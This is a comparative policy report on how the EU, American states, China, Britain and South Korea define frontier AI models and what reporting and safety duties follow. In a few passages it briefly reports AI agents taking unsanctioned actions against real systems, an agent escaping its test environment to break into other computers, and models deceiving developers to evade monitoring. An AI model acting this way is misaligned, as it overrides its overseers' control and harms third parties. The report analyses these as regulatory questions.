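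The difficulty is deciding which models should face the demanding tests. A serious assessment of whether a model can help with a biological weapon takes specialists and time, and most of the 133 services filed in September and October were probably far from being able to help with one. The 2022 rules let officials grade services by their influence on public opinion, type of content, number of users, importance of data and degree of interference in users' activities. None of these measures a model's capability, so a popular poetry app could be graded higher than a specialist model that is good at hacking. The CAC would need to define a frontier model, through a compute threshold, a capability test or a power like the European Commission's to designate individual models.

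Better tests would still not cover a model that its developer never offers to the public. To regulate training, the security of model weights or internal use, China would need rules that apply before a public service exists. The comprehensive AI law would be the obvious place for them.

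## The United Kingdom and other countries: oversight mostly without a threshold

China's filing system covers a model once a company offers it to the public. British officials often see a model earlier, because developers let the government's AI Security Institute test some models before release. No British law requires developers to do this or defines which models are frontier models.

### A description from Bletchley

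The UK government uses a description from the November 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park. The summit's declaration describes frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", along with narrow AI that reaches the same level and could cause harm. A powerful model that can only design proteins might therefore qualify, although the European Commission probably could not designate it.

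Britain's description contains no number and closely resembles the EU's test of "high-impact capabilities". But the EU's test is accompanied by a compute threshold, a notification deadline and a regulator that decides disputed cases, none of which Britain has.

Like the EU's test, the description stays current without amendment because it refers to "today's" models, whereas a fixed threshold of 10^26 operations would have to be amended as models advance.

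Taken literally, the description is also very narrow. It covers only models that match the best, so it excludes one that is six months behind the leader, even if that model could help just as much with a cyberattack. The institute can still test such a model.

### How the institute chooses what to test

The institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. At Bletchley, leading developers agreed that governments should be able to test their models before and after release. The institute arranges access with each company. In late 2024, for example, it and its American counterpart tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before the companies released them.

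The UK's AI Safety Institute could not test every model, so the government said in early 2024 that it would choose models based on how likely they were to have harmful capabilities, how they could affect national security and society, and how easily people could get access to them.

Suppose three models come out in the same month and the institute has staff to test two. One is a leading company's largest model so far. Another is the distilled model from earlier sections, which took 4.4 × 10^24 operations to train, and its developer plans to publish the weights. The third is a routine update to a model the institute tested in the spring. The institute would probably test the first two, because the largest model may have new abilities and a developer can't take back weights once it has published them. The institute can make this choice by judging where it would learn the most from a month of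 testing, without needing a legal definition.

The tests can reveal behaviour that a count of operations would not. In July 2026 the institute reported 19 events, across ten evaluation runs, in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*).

But a developer can refuse access, grant it only days before release, or offer a version of the model that hides what the institute most wants to see. If the institute finds something alarming, it can tell the company and ministers, but it cannot delay the release. Schwab and colleagues found that almost every government evaluation body in their sample likewise lacked the power to act on its findings. The institute's results may still be useful abroad if other governments come to accept them in place of their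 own tests.

### Why a company could not rely on it

Suppose Parliament based a legal duty, backed by fines, on the Bletchley description, and a company is about to train a model. The company expects it to equal the best models at writing software but to be a year behind them in biology. The description leaves unclear whether one strong area is enough. It also leaves unclear whether "today" means the day training starts or the day of release, and whether the comparison includes models that rivals use only internally, which the company can't test and may not know exist.

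A developer in California can usually settle the equivalent question with arithmetic. The British description would leave it to hire lawyers and guess.

The vagueness does little harm as long as testing is voluntary. If the institute picks a model that turns out to be weak, its testers lose a few weeks. Under a statute, a company that misjudged whether its model was covered could be fined or spend money on compliance it did not need.

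### The missing bill

The government has been promising a law since July 2024, when the King's Speech, which sets out its legislative plans, said it would seek to place requirements on developers of the most powerful AI models. As of early December 2026, there was no such law. Britain relies on existing legislation and regulators in areas such as data protection, competition, product safety, employment and online safety, as Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026) explains. These laws apply to AI companies according to what they do with their products, not whether their models are at the frontier.

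Ministers have been inconsistent about whether the existing framework is enough. In September 2026, a government spokesperson said that "we should not assume" it will always be sufficient. In October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that the government was struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address, and a definition depends on both.

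On December 6, Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds argued against a domestic AI law in a BBC interview. He rejected calls to require independent testing of advanced models (Business Quarter, *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing*, 2026). He said that companies in the United States and China do most frontier development, and that British rules adopted alone could restrict the country's access to their technology. He also said that it is "not as easy" as passing a law (Corbett, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, 2026). The interview followed a week of warnings from the prime minister and MI6, the foreign intelligence service (Constantin, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could’*, 2026).

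The argument about access is stronger than the argument about location. The EU and the American states already regulate companies based elsewhere by attaching duties to models that people in their territory can use, and Britain could do the same. Whether companies would then stay away depends on what the law demanded. OpenAI still offers ChatGPT in the EU, more than a year after the EU's duties for the most advanced models began to apply. But Britain is a smaller market, so a company would lose less by skipping it, and a compulsory test that delayed a release by two months might be reason enough to launch there late. Sending the government the safety framework that a company already publishes for California would require almost no extra work. Reynolds's objection is therefore a good argument against mandatory testing, but a weak one against a modest law that borrowed another government's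 definition.

### Twenty jurisdictions compared

Britain is typical in having no threshold. Schwab and colleagues, most of them at Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce, studied twenty "AI middle-powers", which they define as jurisdictions with some influence over AI but no frontier developer. The twenty are the EU, France, Germany, the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Canada, Brazil, Chile, Peru, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, India, Israel, the United Arab Emirates, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa.

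The researchers used California's threshold of 10^26 operations and outside estimates of training compute to decide which countries host a frontier developer. Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada fall below the threshold. The researchers classed Britain as a middle power even though Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, presumably because they attribute DeepMind's models to its American parent.

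Five researchers searched official gazettes, statute databases and government websites between June 8 and July 30, 2026, using the same search terms in every jurisdiction. They relied only on primary texts, not summaries or news reports, and outside experts then checked the findings for each jurisdiction. The data set included documents such as statutes, bills and strategy papers if they defined general-purpose AI or a recognized part of it, such as generative AI, or if they contained rules aimed at risks specific to such AI. Rules about losing control of AI, or about AI that helps people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, always qualified.

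The search produced 101 instruments containing 52 definitions. Of the instruments, 59, or 58 percent, try to govern this kind of AI without defining it. Definitions are most common in guidance and strategy papers, where nobody can be fined for misreading them. Twenty of the instruments are binding law, and only five of those define the class:

| Binding instrument with a definition | Whom its duties reach |
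|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024) | Providers of general-purpose AI models |
| South Korea's Framework Act (2025) | Companies that develop AI or offer products built on it |
| South Korea's Enforcement Decree (2026) | The same companies |
| Australia's online safety standard for designated internet services (2024) | Suppliers of internet services |
| Brazil's Resolution 615 of the National Council of Justice (2025) | Courts, in their own use of AI |

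Of the EU, South Korean, Australian and Brazilian texts, only the EU's and South Korea's require frontier developers to assess risks. The other two do not place this duty on the company that trains a model. Bills in Kenya, Chile, Brazil and Nigeria would also require providers to assess risks, but none had become law by the end of July.

Seventeen of the twenty jurisdictions have at least one definition. Peru, South Africa and Switzerland have none. In fifteen of the seventeen, a model is covered if it fits a written description, produces a certain type of content, or both. Only the EU and South Korea also use a capability trigger, such as a compute threshold, and according to the researchers' coding, only those two can designate a model.

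Many of the written descriptions could not identify a frontier model even roughly. The researchers looked for six features in each definition:

- large scale
- the ability to perform a variety of tasks
- training on vast unlabeled data
- use as a foundation for other AI systems
- advanced performance
- potentially high impact because of reach and risk

Just over two-thirds of the definitions don't mention the variety of tasks a model can perform. Eighteen contain none of the six features because they define generative AI only by its output. Such a definition doesn't distinguish a student's small image generator from the strongest model in the world. It works for a rule about labeling fake videos, but it can't help regulators decide which weights need protection from theft.

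The United Kingdom has six definitions, as many as any jurisdiction in the sample, but all are in non-binding texts. Together they cover three of the six features (the variety of tasks, the unlabeled data and advanced performance), but not scale. The EU's definitions are the only ones that together cover all six, and Australia's cover five.

Britain also accounts for ten of the provisions in the sample that direct a public authority to assess the broad risks of such AI, about a third of the total. Many of these set up risk registers, coordination centers or monitoring by regulators. They add to what the government knows about AI but require nothing from the companies that build it.

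### How far to trust the count

The researchers drew their six features partly from the EU AI Act, which is also in the sample. They acknowledge that this partly explains the EU's perfect score. Counting definitions of generative AI could also have skewed the results toward rules about outputs. When the researchers checked this by removing the twelve instruments that qualified only through such a definition, the main pattern became sharper.

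The team used AI models to extract much of the material and to help translate texts in Arabic, German, Hebrew and Korean, which none of its members read well enough. They checked passages by translating them back, and experts settled discrepancies. Some errors may remain, and they would matter most for Korea, where the exact wording of a legal test is important.

The sample is not random, so the percentages describe only these twenty jurisdictions. The study covers the text of documents rather than company conduct, and it excludes voluntary industry commitments and anything related to national security. British oversight of frontier models depends heavily on voluntary access and focuses strongly on security, so the data set probably understates how much the government learns about these models.

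The 58 percent figure is also less serious than it sounds, because some laws don't need to define a class of models. A law against AI-generated sexual images of children, for example, prohibits the images however they were made. The finding about the fifteen jurisdictions is more informative. It is also more reliable, because a number or a power to designate is easier to spot in a legal text than an abstract feature such as generality.

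There is some disagreement about whether these governments should write rules for model developers at all. The analyst Anton Leicht, whose view the study discusses, argues that countries without a frontier developer have little leverage over the companies that build the models and would do better to govern how people deploy them. Reynolds takes a similar position. Schwab and colleagues reply that such countries can close many gaps in their own laws without waiting for an international agreement. Leicht is probably right that a country such as Peru could not force a developer to retrain a model. But telling a company whether it must report a serious incident takes far less leverage, and mainly requires a definition that the company can apply.

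### South Korea's three conditions

South Korea has tried to write one. CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* is an English translation of the country's main AI law, often called the AI Basic Act, which took effect on January 22, 2026. Much of the act concerns particular uses, such as "high-impact" AI that assesses schoolchildren, or the labeling of generated content. Article 32 deals with the most powerful AI, and Article 24 of the enforcement decree, which took effect on the same day, says what that means. According to the law firm Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), it covers AI that meets all three of these conditions:

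- its training used a cumulative total of 10^26 floating-point operations or more
- it applies cutting-edge AI technology
- it is likely to have widespread and significant effects on fundamental rights

*South Korea AI Basic Act*, from the US Commerce Department's International Trade Administration, gives American exporters the same three criteria. A company whose AI meets them must report to the science minister on how it identified, assessed and reduced risks throughout the AI's lifecycle, and on its system for managing those risks.

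The ministry took the American figure into account when it set the compute threshold. Exceeding the threshold is enough for a model to be covered in California, but is only one of the conditions in Korea. A model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations that performs no better than last year's models might not be covered in Korea, because its technology is arguably not cutting-edge.

The EU also combines a numerical threshold with a judgment about capability, but that judgment can include models below the threshold as well as exclude models above it. Korea's two extra conditions can only exclude models, so its definition, like California's, misses efficient models that fall below the threshold. It also leaves companies above the threshold unsure whether they are covered.

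The condition about fundamental rights does not fit some frontier risks neatly. A developer that used a model only internally could argue that the model had no widespread effect on rights, whereas California's law covers such a model. But helping someone make a biological weapon clearly threatens people's right to life, and the ministry could read the condition broadly. On the day the act took effect, the ministry published guidelines on which systems and companies the duty covers, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and Information and Communication Technology adopted guidelines*.

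Company size matters in Korea too, though not for deciding whether a model is covered. A foreign company with no office in the country must appoint a local representative if it passes any of three thresholds: total revenue of 1 trillion won (about $662 million) in the previous year, revenue of 10 billion won from AI services, or an average of a million Korean users a day over three months. If the company's AI meets the conditions in Article 24, the representative handles the safety report.

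### Whether any model meets them

Jie (2026) reported in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* that when the act took effect, the South Korean government believed no model in Korea or abroad met the criteria. While drafting the decree, the government had said that no model reached the compute threshold of 10^26 operations, but that it expected some to do so, the Asia Business Daily reported in September 2025.

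That is hard to reconcile with the outside estimates. By September 2025, xAI had released both Grok 3 and Grok 4, and both would exceed the threshold even if Epoch AI's estimates for them were too high by a factor of three. The ministry may not have wanted to rely on figures that the developer had not confirmed. By January it could also have thought that neither model met the other two conditions, though a model among the strongest of 2025 surely used cutting-edge technology.

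The government's assessment is almost a year old, and developers have released stronger models since. Some of these may well exceed 10^26 operations, though their greater ability doesn't prove it. At least two models probably meet the compute condition, but when the law took effect, the government had recognized none as meeting all three conditions.

The answer has few practical consequences for now, because the ministry has promised a grace period of at least a year. During that time it will investigate or fine companies only in exceptional cases, such as those involving deaths or human rights violations. After that, the largest fine is 30 million won, about $20,300, and a company that breaks the safety rules can be fined only if it then ignores a corrective order. The EU's fines can be hundreds of times larger. The EU's and California's safety duties for frontier AI applied before Korea's,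 although officials called Korea's the first in the world.

*고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026) reports nine bills to amend the act between June 22 and August 3. Kim Sung-won of the People Power Party and other lawmakers proposed one that would let the state designate and manage models that could seriously endanger national security or public safety. They argue that the current law has only general provisions on high-impact AI and no proper safety regime for high-risk models.

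Kim's bill raises a doubt about the finding by Schwab and colleagues that Korea can already designate models. They may have been thinking of a different procedure, in which a company asks the minister whether its product counts as high-impact AI. The answer depends on how people use the product, and the procedure would not let officials designate a dangerous model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. The bill might let them do so, which would bring Korea's system much closer to the EU's.

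## The harms each law is written to prevent

Two laws can cover the same model but require different things of its developer. Suppose a company trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and is large enough that every duty in California's law applies to it. Tests show that the model is unusually good at changing people's political opinions. The EU requires the company to assess whether that ability could do large-scale harm, but California doesn't require the company's safety framework to mention it, because political manipulation is not among the dangers the state lists.

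| | California, New York and Illinois | EU | China | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central term | Catastrophic risk | Systemic risk | 31 risks in a national standard | No statutory term |
| Harm | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, from a single incident | A significant impact on the EU market, through a model's reach or its effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole | Mainly prohibited content, discrimination and violations of commercial or personal rights | Serious threats to security |
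| The model's part in it | Expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight; or evading control | The risk is specific to high-impact capabilities and can spread at scale through products built on the model | Its training data or answers are unacceptable | No fixed test |
| Dangers singled out for assessment | The same three routes | In the code of practice: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyber offense; harmful manipulation | All 31 | The institute chooses |

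### Catastrophic risk in the American states

The three states define catastrophic risk in the same words. In the text that AGORA reproduces, the risk must be foreseeable and material, and the model must "materially contribute" to the harm. Property includes intangible property, so the theft of $2 billion in cryptocurrency by a model acting on its own would qualify. A fall in share prices does not count as property damage.

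All the harm must come from a single incident. If a model stole $20 million from each of 100 banks, the total would be $2 billion, but the risk would be catastrophic only if the thefts counted as one incident.

The listed routes can matter more than the numbers. The list covers a model that helps a person build a biological weapon, but its cyberattack route requires the model to act with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision. If a gang directed a model step by step to shut down a power grid and 200 people died, the attack would fall outside the definition unless the model had also evaded its developer's or user's control. California's legislature may not have intended this, since it listed AI-enabled hacking among the dangers of malicious use in its findings.

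The definition also excludes information that is publicly available in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model. A developer can therefore cite a textbook that contains the same instructions, but not a rival's chatbot.

### Systemic risk and other aims

The EU's definition of systemic risk, in Article 3(65) of the AI Act, requires a link to high-impact capabilities but sets no minimum number of deaths or dollar amount of damage. Biased advice about job applicants, for example, can violate fundamental rights, but it is probably not a systemic risk because much weaker models can give it too.

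The code of practice makes the definition easier to apply by specifying four risks that every signatory must assess, and it also requires signatories to look for others. CSET describes the code as a voluntary tool for complying with the act, so a company that doesn't sign must still fulfill the act's duties but can do so in another way.

China's standard covers harms on a much smaller scale than California's law does. A single answer that incites separatism counts as a failure in the standard's tests. California's law would not cover such answers, however many a model produced.

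When the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in 2025, it said the institute would focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and not on bias or freedom of speech. That remit includes crimes far below California's threshold for harm but leaves out much of what the EU means by fundamental rights.

### What developers must report, and how fast

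The American states use a second definition for reporting. A "critical safety incident" is any of these:

- unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model's use of deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

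Only the deception category can apply before anyone is harmed. Amendments in 2025 narrowed some of the other categories to incidents that result in harm, according to the California State Assembly. New York later adopted California's definition. Its original text had tied incidents to the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or $1 billion in damage, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026).

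If an AI agent escapes its test environment and breaks into another company's computers, as happened to Hugging Face, but nobody is hurt, the developer does not have to report the incident as a loss of control. The developer would have to report it only if the agent had also deceived its developer in the way the deception category describes.

The EU act's "serious incident" covers more kinds of harm. As DLA Piper (2025) quotes it, this is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to one of several outcomes, and a single death is enough. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets a different deadline for each type of harm:

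| | What has happened | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | The AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| EU code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days | Same |
| EU code | Death of a person | 10 days | Same |
| EU code | Serious harm to physical or mental health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days | Same |
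| California | Critical safety incident | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |

Secondary sources disagree about the Illinois deadline, but the enacted text from the state's General Assembly sets it at 72 hours. In all three states, a developer must also tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if it finds that such an incident could soon kill or seriously injure someone.

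The reporting periods start at different times. California's 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident. In New York and Illinois, the 72 hours can start as soon as the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. Under the EU code, the period starts when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement, and the company must report even if it only suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that there is a causal link.

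The states' reporting forms require only the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of the model. Under the EU code, a company also reports the chain of events, the victims, its response and eventually a root cause analysis.

The code's five-day category covers cybersecurity breaches, but the act's definition of a serious incident doesn't mention them, and the code's glossary gives the act's definitions priority. If someone stole a model's weights and had not yet used them, the company could argue that no serious incident had occurred. The Commission could answer that the theft itself was serious harm to property, so reporting it would be safer.

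### One attack on a hospital network

Suppose hackers use a frontier model to break into the computers of a Belgian hospital network. The attack begins on March 1, 2027, disrupts the hospitals for a week, and costs $80 million. Two patients die. On the morning of March 20, investigators show the developer convincing evidence that its model helped. The developer has signed the EU code, and all the laws cover both the company and the model.

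The developer does not have to report the attack in California, New York or Illinois. The hackers used an ordinary account, so they did not steal or gain unauthorized access to the weights. The model did what its users wanted and did not deceive its developer. The remaining ground for reporting is harm from a catastrophic risk, but two deaths and $80 million are far below the thresholds. Delayed treatment might have seriously injured enough other patients to bring the total above 50. Even then, the attack would not qualify under the cyberattack route, because people directed it. The 24-hour rule doesn't require a report either, because it applies only to critical safety incidents.

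In the EU, the attack is reportable on several grounds. The two-day deadline applies only if the disruption was irreversible. Standard Intelligence's *Serious incident reporting* says that the Commission interprets this narrowly in draft guidance, to mean that infrastructure must be rebuilt, essential data can't be recovered, or specialized equipment can't be repaired. The guidance is for a separate duty covering high-risk AI systems, but the definition is the same. If the hospitals permanently lost essential patient records, the developer must report to the AI Office by March 22. If they recovered their records and equipment, the earliest deadline is March 25, under the five-day rule for serious cybersecurity breaches. If the deaths were the only ground for reporting, the developer would have until March 30.

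If the incident remains unresolved, the company must send an update within four weeks of the first report. It must send a final report within 60 days after the incident is resolved. A developer that had not signed the code would still have to report "without undue delay" under the act, but would not have these fixed deadlines.

A change in how the hackers got the model would change the American result:

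| | Hackers used an ordinary account | Hackers used stolen weights |
|---|---|---|
| California | No report required | By April 4 |
| New York | No report required | By the morning of March 23 |
| Illinois | No report required | By the morning of March 23 |
| EU code | By March 25, or March 22 if irreversible | Same |

The states would also require a report if the model had escaped its developer's control and attacked the hospitals on its own. But if the developer had openly published the weights, the hackers would not have needed to steal them, and the states would again require no report. A regulator has no obvious reason to care about two deaths in some of these cases but not in others.

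In Britain, the developer could tell the AI Security Institute but would not have to. Schwab and colleagues found that the country's only operative provision on reporting such incidents calls for firms to have reporting procedures, but not to make reports. China's Interim Measures require a provider that discovers a user using its service for illegal activity to act against the user and report to the relevant authorities. The Measures set no deadline in days and would apply only if the hackers had used a service offered to the public in mainland China.

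### Testing incident rules on real cases

The hospital attack is hypothetical, but researchers have found similar gaps using real incidents. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) sets out eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response. The criteria draw on AI rules and on older systems for handling disease outbreaks, financial failures, cyberattacks and nuclear accidents.

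They then applied the criteria to ten incidents. For each, they asked whether it would have triggered a response, at which step, and on what evidence available at the time. They also changed details, such as the number of affected countries, to see when the result changed. Under the criteria, five incidents warranted an international response, two warranted an alert, and three were discarded. They used California's law and the EU act for comparison but did not apply both laws to all ten incidents.

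The criteria worked best for sudden, severe events in which AI played a clear part. For example, they led to immediate escalation when a Chinese-linked group used Anthropic's Claude Code to spy on critical infrastructure in several countries. California's definition would probably not cover that case, because there were no reported deaths or injuries.

Gomez and colleagues identify four features of existing rules that cause them to miss incidents:

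- Most triggers require confirmed harm. A developer may see a model help someone with a weapon but never learn what that person did next.
- The rules assess incidents one at a time. At its peak, Grok's image generator produced about 6,700 non-consensual sexualized images an hour, and the total harm was much greater than that of any single image.
- Some tests are impractical. A developer can't easily tell from its own data whether someone has breached a fundamental-rights obligation, while California's numerical thresholds are clear but very high.
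- The rules look for events with a beginning and an end. They can miss continuing problems, such as the roughly 500,000 ChatGPT users a week who showed warning signs of serious mental illness.

The finding about confirmed harm is the most convincing. International health rules require countries to report even one case of smallpox. The theft of a frontier model's weights could justify a similar rule, because waiting for the first death could leave authorities no time to prevent it.

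The study is less precise about California's thresholds. It quotes a definition from the law's whistleblower provisions, which can cover weight theft that causes only property damage. The definition for reporting requires death or bodily injury, so the gap is larger than the study suggests. However, the 50-person threshold applies only to harm from a catastrophic risk, and a single injury from weight theft or loss of control is enough to require reporting.

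In the study, the combined harm from the Grok images and from chatbots' psychological effects was supposed to be severe enough to trigger escalation, but neither case reached the required level in any single category when the researchers used numerical descriptions of severity. The result therefore seems to have depended on their judgment, and they acknowledge that other assessors might disagree. The study's ten incidents are also too few to estimate how often the actual laws would miss something.

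The researchers found no binding AI rules that require developers to report near misses, in which an accident almost happens. The EU code partly covers them. A near miss can be a reason to update a model's safety report, which the company must then give to the AI Office within five business days of confirming the update. Reports on serious incidents must also include any related patterns, such as data on near misses. But a company that decides a near miss does not undermine its earlier risk assessment might not have to tell anyone promptly.

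For continuing harms, Gomez and colleagues propose borrowing a method from banking. Banks track fraud losses and escalate when they exceed a set tolerance. AI companies could track signs of psychological harm among users and report when the rate rises sharply or stays high. If 0.07 percent of users normally showed such signs, for instance, a rule might require a report when the share reached 0.1 percent. Companies would first need to agree on what to count, because OpenAI and Anthropic measure overlapping but different things. Regulators would also have to approve the starting level, or a company whose product was already doing a lot of harm could treat that level as normal.

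## How the laws sort the same models, and what that costs

A company that offers one model in several countries has to apply a different test in each. The table below applies the tests to six invented models. Four columns cover adopted laws. The other two cover New York's original 2025 text, which amendments have replaced, and the FRONTIER Act, which is still a bill.

We make a few assumptions about the models and their developers. The developers of A and F each have $20 billion in annual revenue and spend $5 billion a year on AI development. B is on sale in Europe and the United States. C's laboratory offers the model for free everywhere except mainland China, and spent its $3 billion on AI development over the past three years. A small company made D by training on the private outputs of another company's frontier model, and the total for D includes generating those outputs.

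| Model | EU | California | New York, amended | China | New York's 2025 text | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 2 × 10^26 operations, $20 billion in revenue, sold worldwide | Systemic risk, since it is over 10^25 | Frontier model, large developer | Same as California | Must file, since the mainland public can use it | Frontier model, large developer | Frontier model, very large developer |
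| B: 4 × 10^25, European firm with $100 million in revenue | Systemic risk, unless the firm rebuts the presumption | Outside, since it is under 10^26 | Outside, under 10^26 | Outside, since it has no public service there | Outside, under 10^26 | Outside, under 10^26 |
| C: 1.5 × 10^26, laboratory with no revenue and $3 billion spent | Systemic risk, since it is over 10^25 and free access counts | Frontier model, lower tier, since it has no revenue | Same as California | Outside, no public service there | Frontier model, large developer, since its compute cost over $100 million | Frontier model, lowest tier, since it fails the revenue test |
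| D: 5 × 10^24, distilled, open weights, near-frontier ability | General-purpose model. **Unclear** whether the Commission would designate it | Outside, under 10^26 | Outside, under 10^26 | **Unclear** whether posting weights counts as providing a service | **Unclear** whether it is a frontier model, but its developer has no duties either way | Outside, under 10^26 |
| E: 10^22, chatbot for the Chinese public | Outside, since nobody offers it there | Outside, under 10^26 | Outside, under 10^26 | Must file, since the public uses it | Outside, under 10^26 | Outside, under 10^26 |
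| F: 3 × 10^26, used only inside its developer | **Unclear** whether internal use puts it on the market | Frontier model, large developer, since release is not a condition | **Unclear** if the company builds and runs it mostly outside the state | Outside, no public service | **Unclear** if staff use it only to develop AI | Frontier model, very large developer |

A is the only model that all four adopted laws clearly cover. Of the six models, the EU clearly places A, B and C in its upper category, while California clearly places A, C and F in its own.

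### The laboratory without revenue

A and C took similar amounts of compute, but C's laboratory does not have to publish a safety framework in California or New York. It does have to report critical safety incidents, but California's law and the amended text in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) provide civil penalties only against large developers that fail to do so.

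The original text of New York's law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), would have classified the laboratory as a large developer, because training the model cost about $170 million at $2 per chip-hour.

The FRONTIER Act would also put C in its lowest tier, but its U.S. House text allows fines of up to $1 million per violation against any frontier developer and counts each day as a separate violation.

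In the EU, it makes no difference that C's laboratory charges nothing. The European Commission counts free supply in the course of a commercial activity as placing a model on the market, and an investor-funded laboratory would struggle to argue that its work is not commercial.

### The distilled model

D is a general-purpose model in the EU, but its open license exempts the developer from some duties. Article 53, which Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces, lifts the documentation duties but still requires a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk, so if the Commission designated D as one, the small company would have to document the model as well as assess its risks.

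The answer might change if A's developer had distilled D from A itself. The European Commission's guidelines treat everything a provider does after a large pretraining run as work on the same model, and mention distillation among the techniques that make it hard to say where a model ends. The Commission could therefore argue that D is a version of A and so carries systemic risk. But the guidelines also exclude the parent model's training compute from the distilled model's total, which suggests that D should count as a separate model. It is unclear which argument would win.

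A small change in technique can also change a model's compute total. In *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, Maldonado lists pruning alongside distillation as a cheap way to get a small, capable model from a large one. Pruning removes parts of a trained network. If a company pruned A down to D's size, the result would contain some of A's own weights, so its compute total would start at 2 × 10^26 under both the EU's and California's counting rules. D's total is a fortieth of that, although users might not be able to tell the pruned model from D.

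All of D's compute would cost about $5.6 million at $2 per chip-hour, just above the $5 million minimum for distilled models in New York's original text. But the New York State Senate text counted only the cost of the final training run, at average published cloud prices. Generating the training data can take most of the compute in distillation, so D could easily have fallen below the minimum.

### The model that nobody outside can use

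California's definition of a frontier model does not depend on release, and its definition of a frontier developer does not mention location. New York's amended law applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state. If the company trained F in Texas and runs it there, but one employee logs in from Manhattan, F might count as operating partly in New York. The company could argue that F operates where the servers are.

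The original New York law defined "deploy" to include a developer's own use of a model, except for training, developing or evaluating the model. A company whose staff used F to write ordinary software would have deployed it. If they used F only to help build the next model, the company could have claimed the exception for development, though the text seems to refer to development of F itself.

The EU's position depends partly on what the company intends. The European Commission expected companies to notify it if, when the duties began, they were training systemic-risk models that they planned to place on the market. F's developer could argue that it doesn't have to notify the Commission because it has no such plan. That argument would be harder to defend if F's work affected people's rights in the EU, or if the company later decided to sell access.

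### Similar duties, different scope

For a developer like A's, which every regime covers, what matters is how much the duties themselves differ. The broadest comparison comes from CSIS, which examined nine frameworks:

- the California, New York and Illinois laws
- California's vetoed 2024 bill, and bills in Michigan and Massachusetts
- the safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice
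- the voluntary commitments that AI companies made for the 2024 Seoul summit
- a proposal by Anthropic for a transparency law

All nine share the core duties of publishing a safety framework and assessing and reducing risks. All but Anthropic's proposal include security measures, such as protecting model weights from theft. They differ more on outside evaluation. Illinois requires it, the EU code requires it with exceptions, and California and New York only require large developers to disclose how much they used it.

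The frameworks agree much less about what to govern. Michigan's bill, for example, would cover a model that cost more than $5 million in compute if its developer had spent more than $100 million on models in the previous year. Model D would probably meet the $5 million threshold, but its developer would not meet the $100 million one.

The choice of frameworks probably makes the agreement look broader than it is. Six of the nine come from American states, whose legislators borrowed from one another, and none comes from China or South Korea. CSIS also attributes the agreement partly to a small group of participants. Yoshua Bengio supported California's vetoed bill and then led a working group on the EU code. Rishi Bommasani helped lead another of the code's groups and coauthored the report that California's governor commissioned. Many of the same companies commented on all the drafts.

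Even so, the shared duties are a reasonable basis for comparison at the frontier. In *CA's SB 53, EU AI Act are both governance frameworks*, Fine concludes that the EU and California laws have little in common beyond being governance frameworks. But she compares California's law with the whole AI Act, including its rules for high-risk systems, many of which apply to companies that will never train a frontier model.

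### One safety document or several

A large developer could probably write one safety framework for both California and New York. The two laws list the same ten topics, from thresholds for dangerous capabilities to the risks of internal use. New York requires a description "in detail", so a document that satisfies New York should also satisfy California. Both states also let developers include the information required at a model's release in a longer document, such as the system card that many companies already publish. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, New York's move toward California's text may make it easier to comply in several states.

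Adding the EU code would mean covering harmful manipulation as well as the dangers on the American list. A company could do this, but it has a legal reason to keep the documents separate. California and New York require each large developer to follow the framework it publishes, and both can fine it if it doesn't. If a company included its EU commitments on manipulation in the same document, a state attorney general might try to enforce those too. The company would also have to publish a justification in both states within 30 days of any material change, even one that concerned only the EU.

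Evidence on what companies do is limited. CSIS cites a 2025 study by researchers at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, who compared several companies' public frameworks with the EU code and found a great deal of alignment. The study supports the view that one set of internal practices can meet several laws, though companies could still put similar content in one document or several. Fine expects companies covered by both laws to need governance programs that integrate the two. The most practical approach may be to test models through a single process, then use the results to write a separate document for each law.

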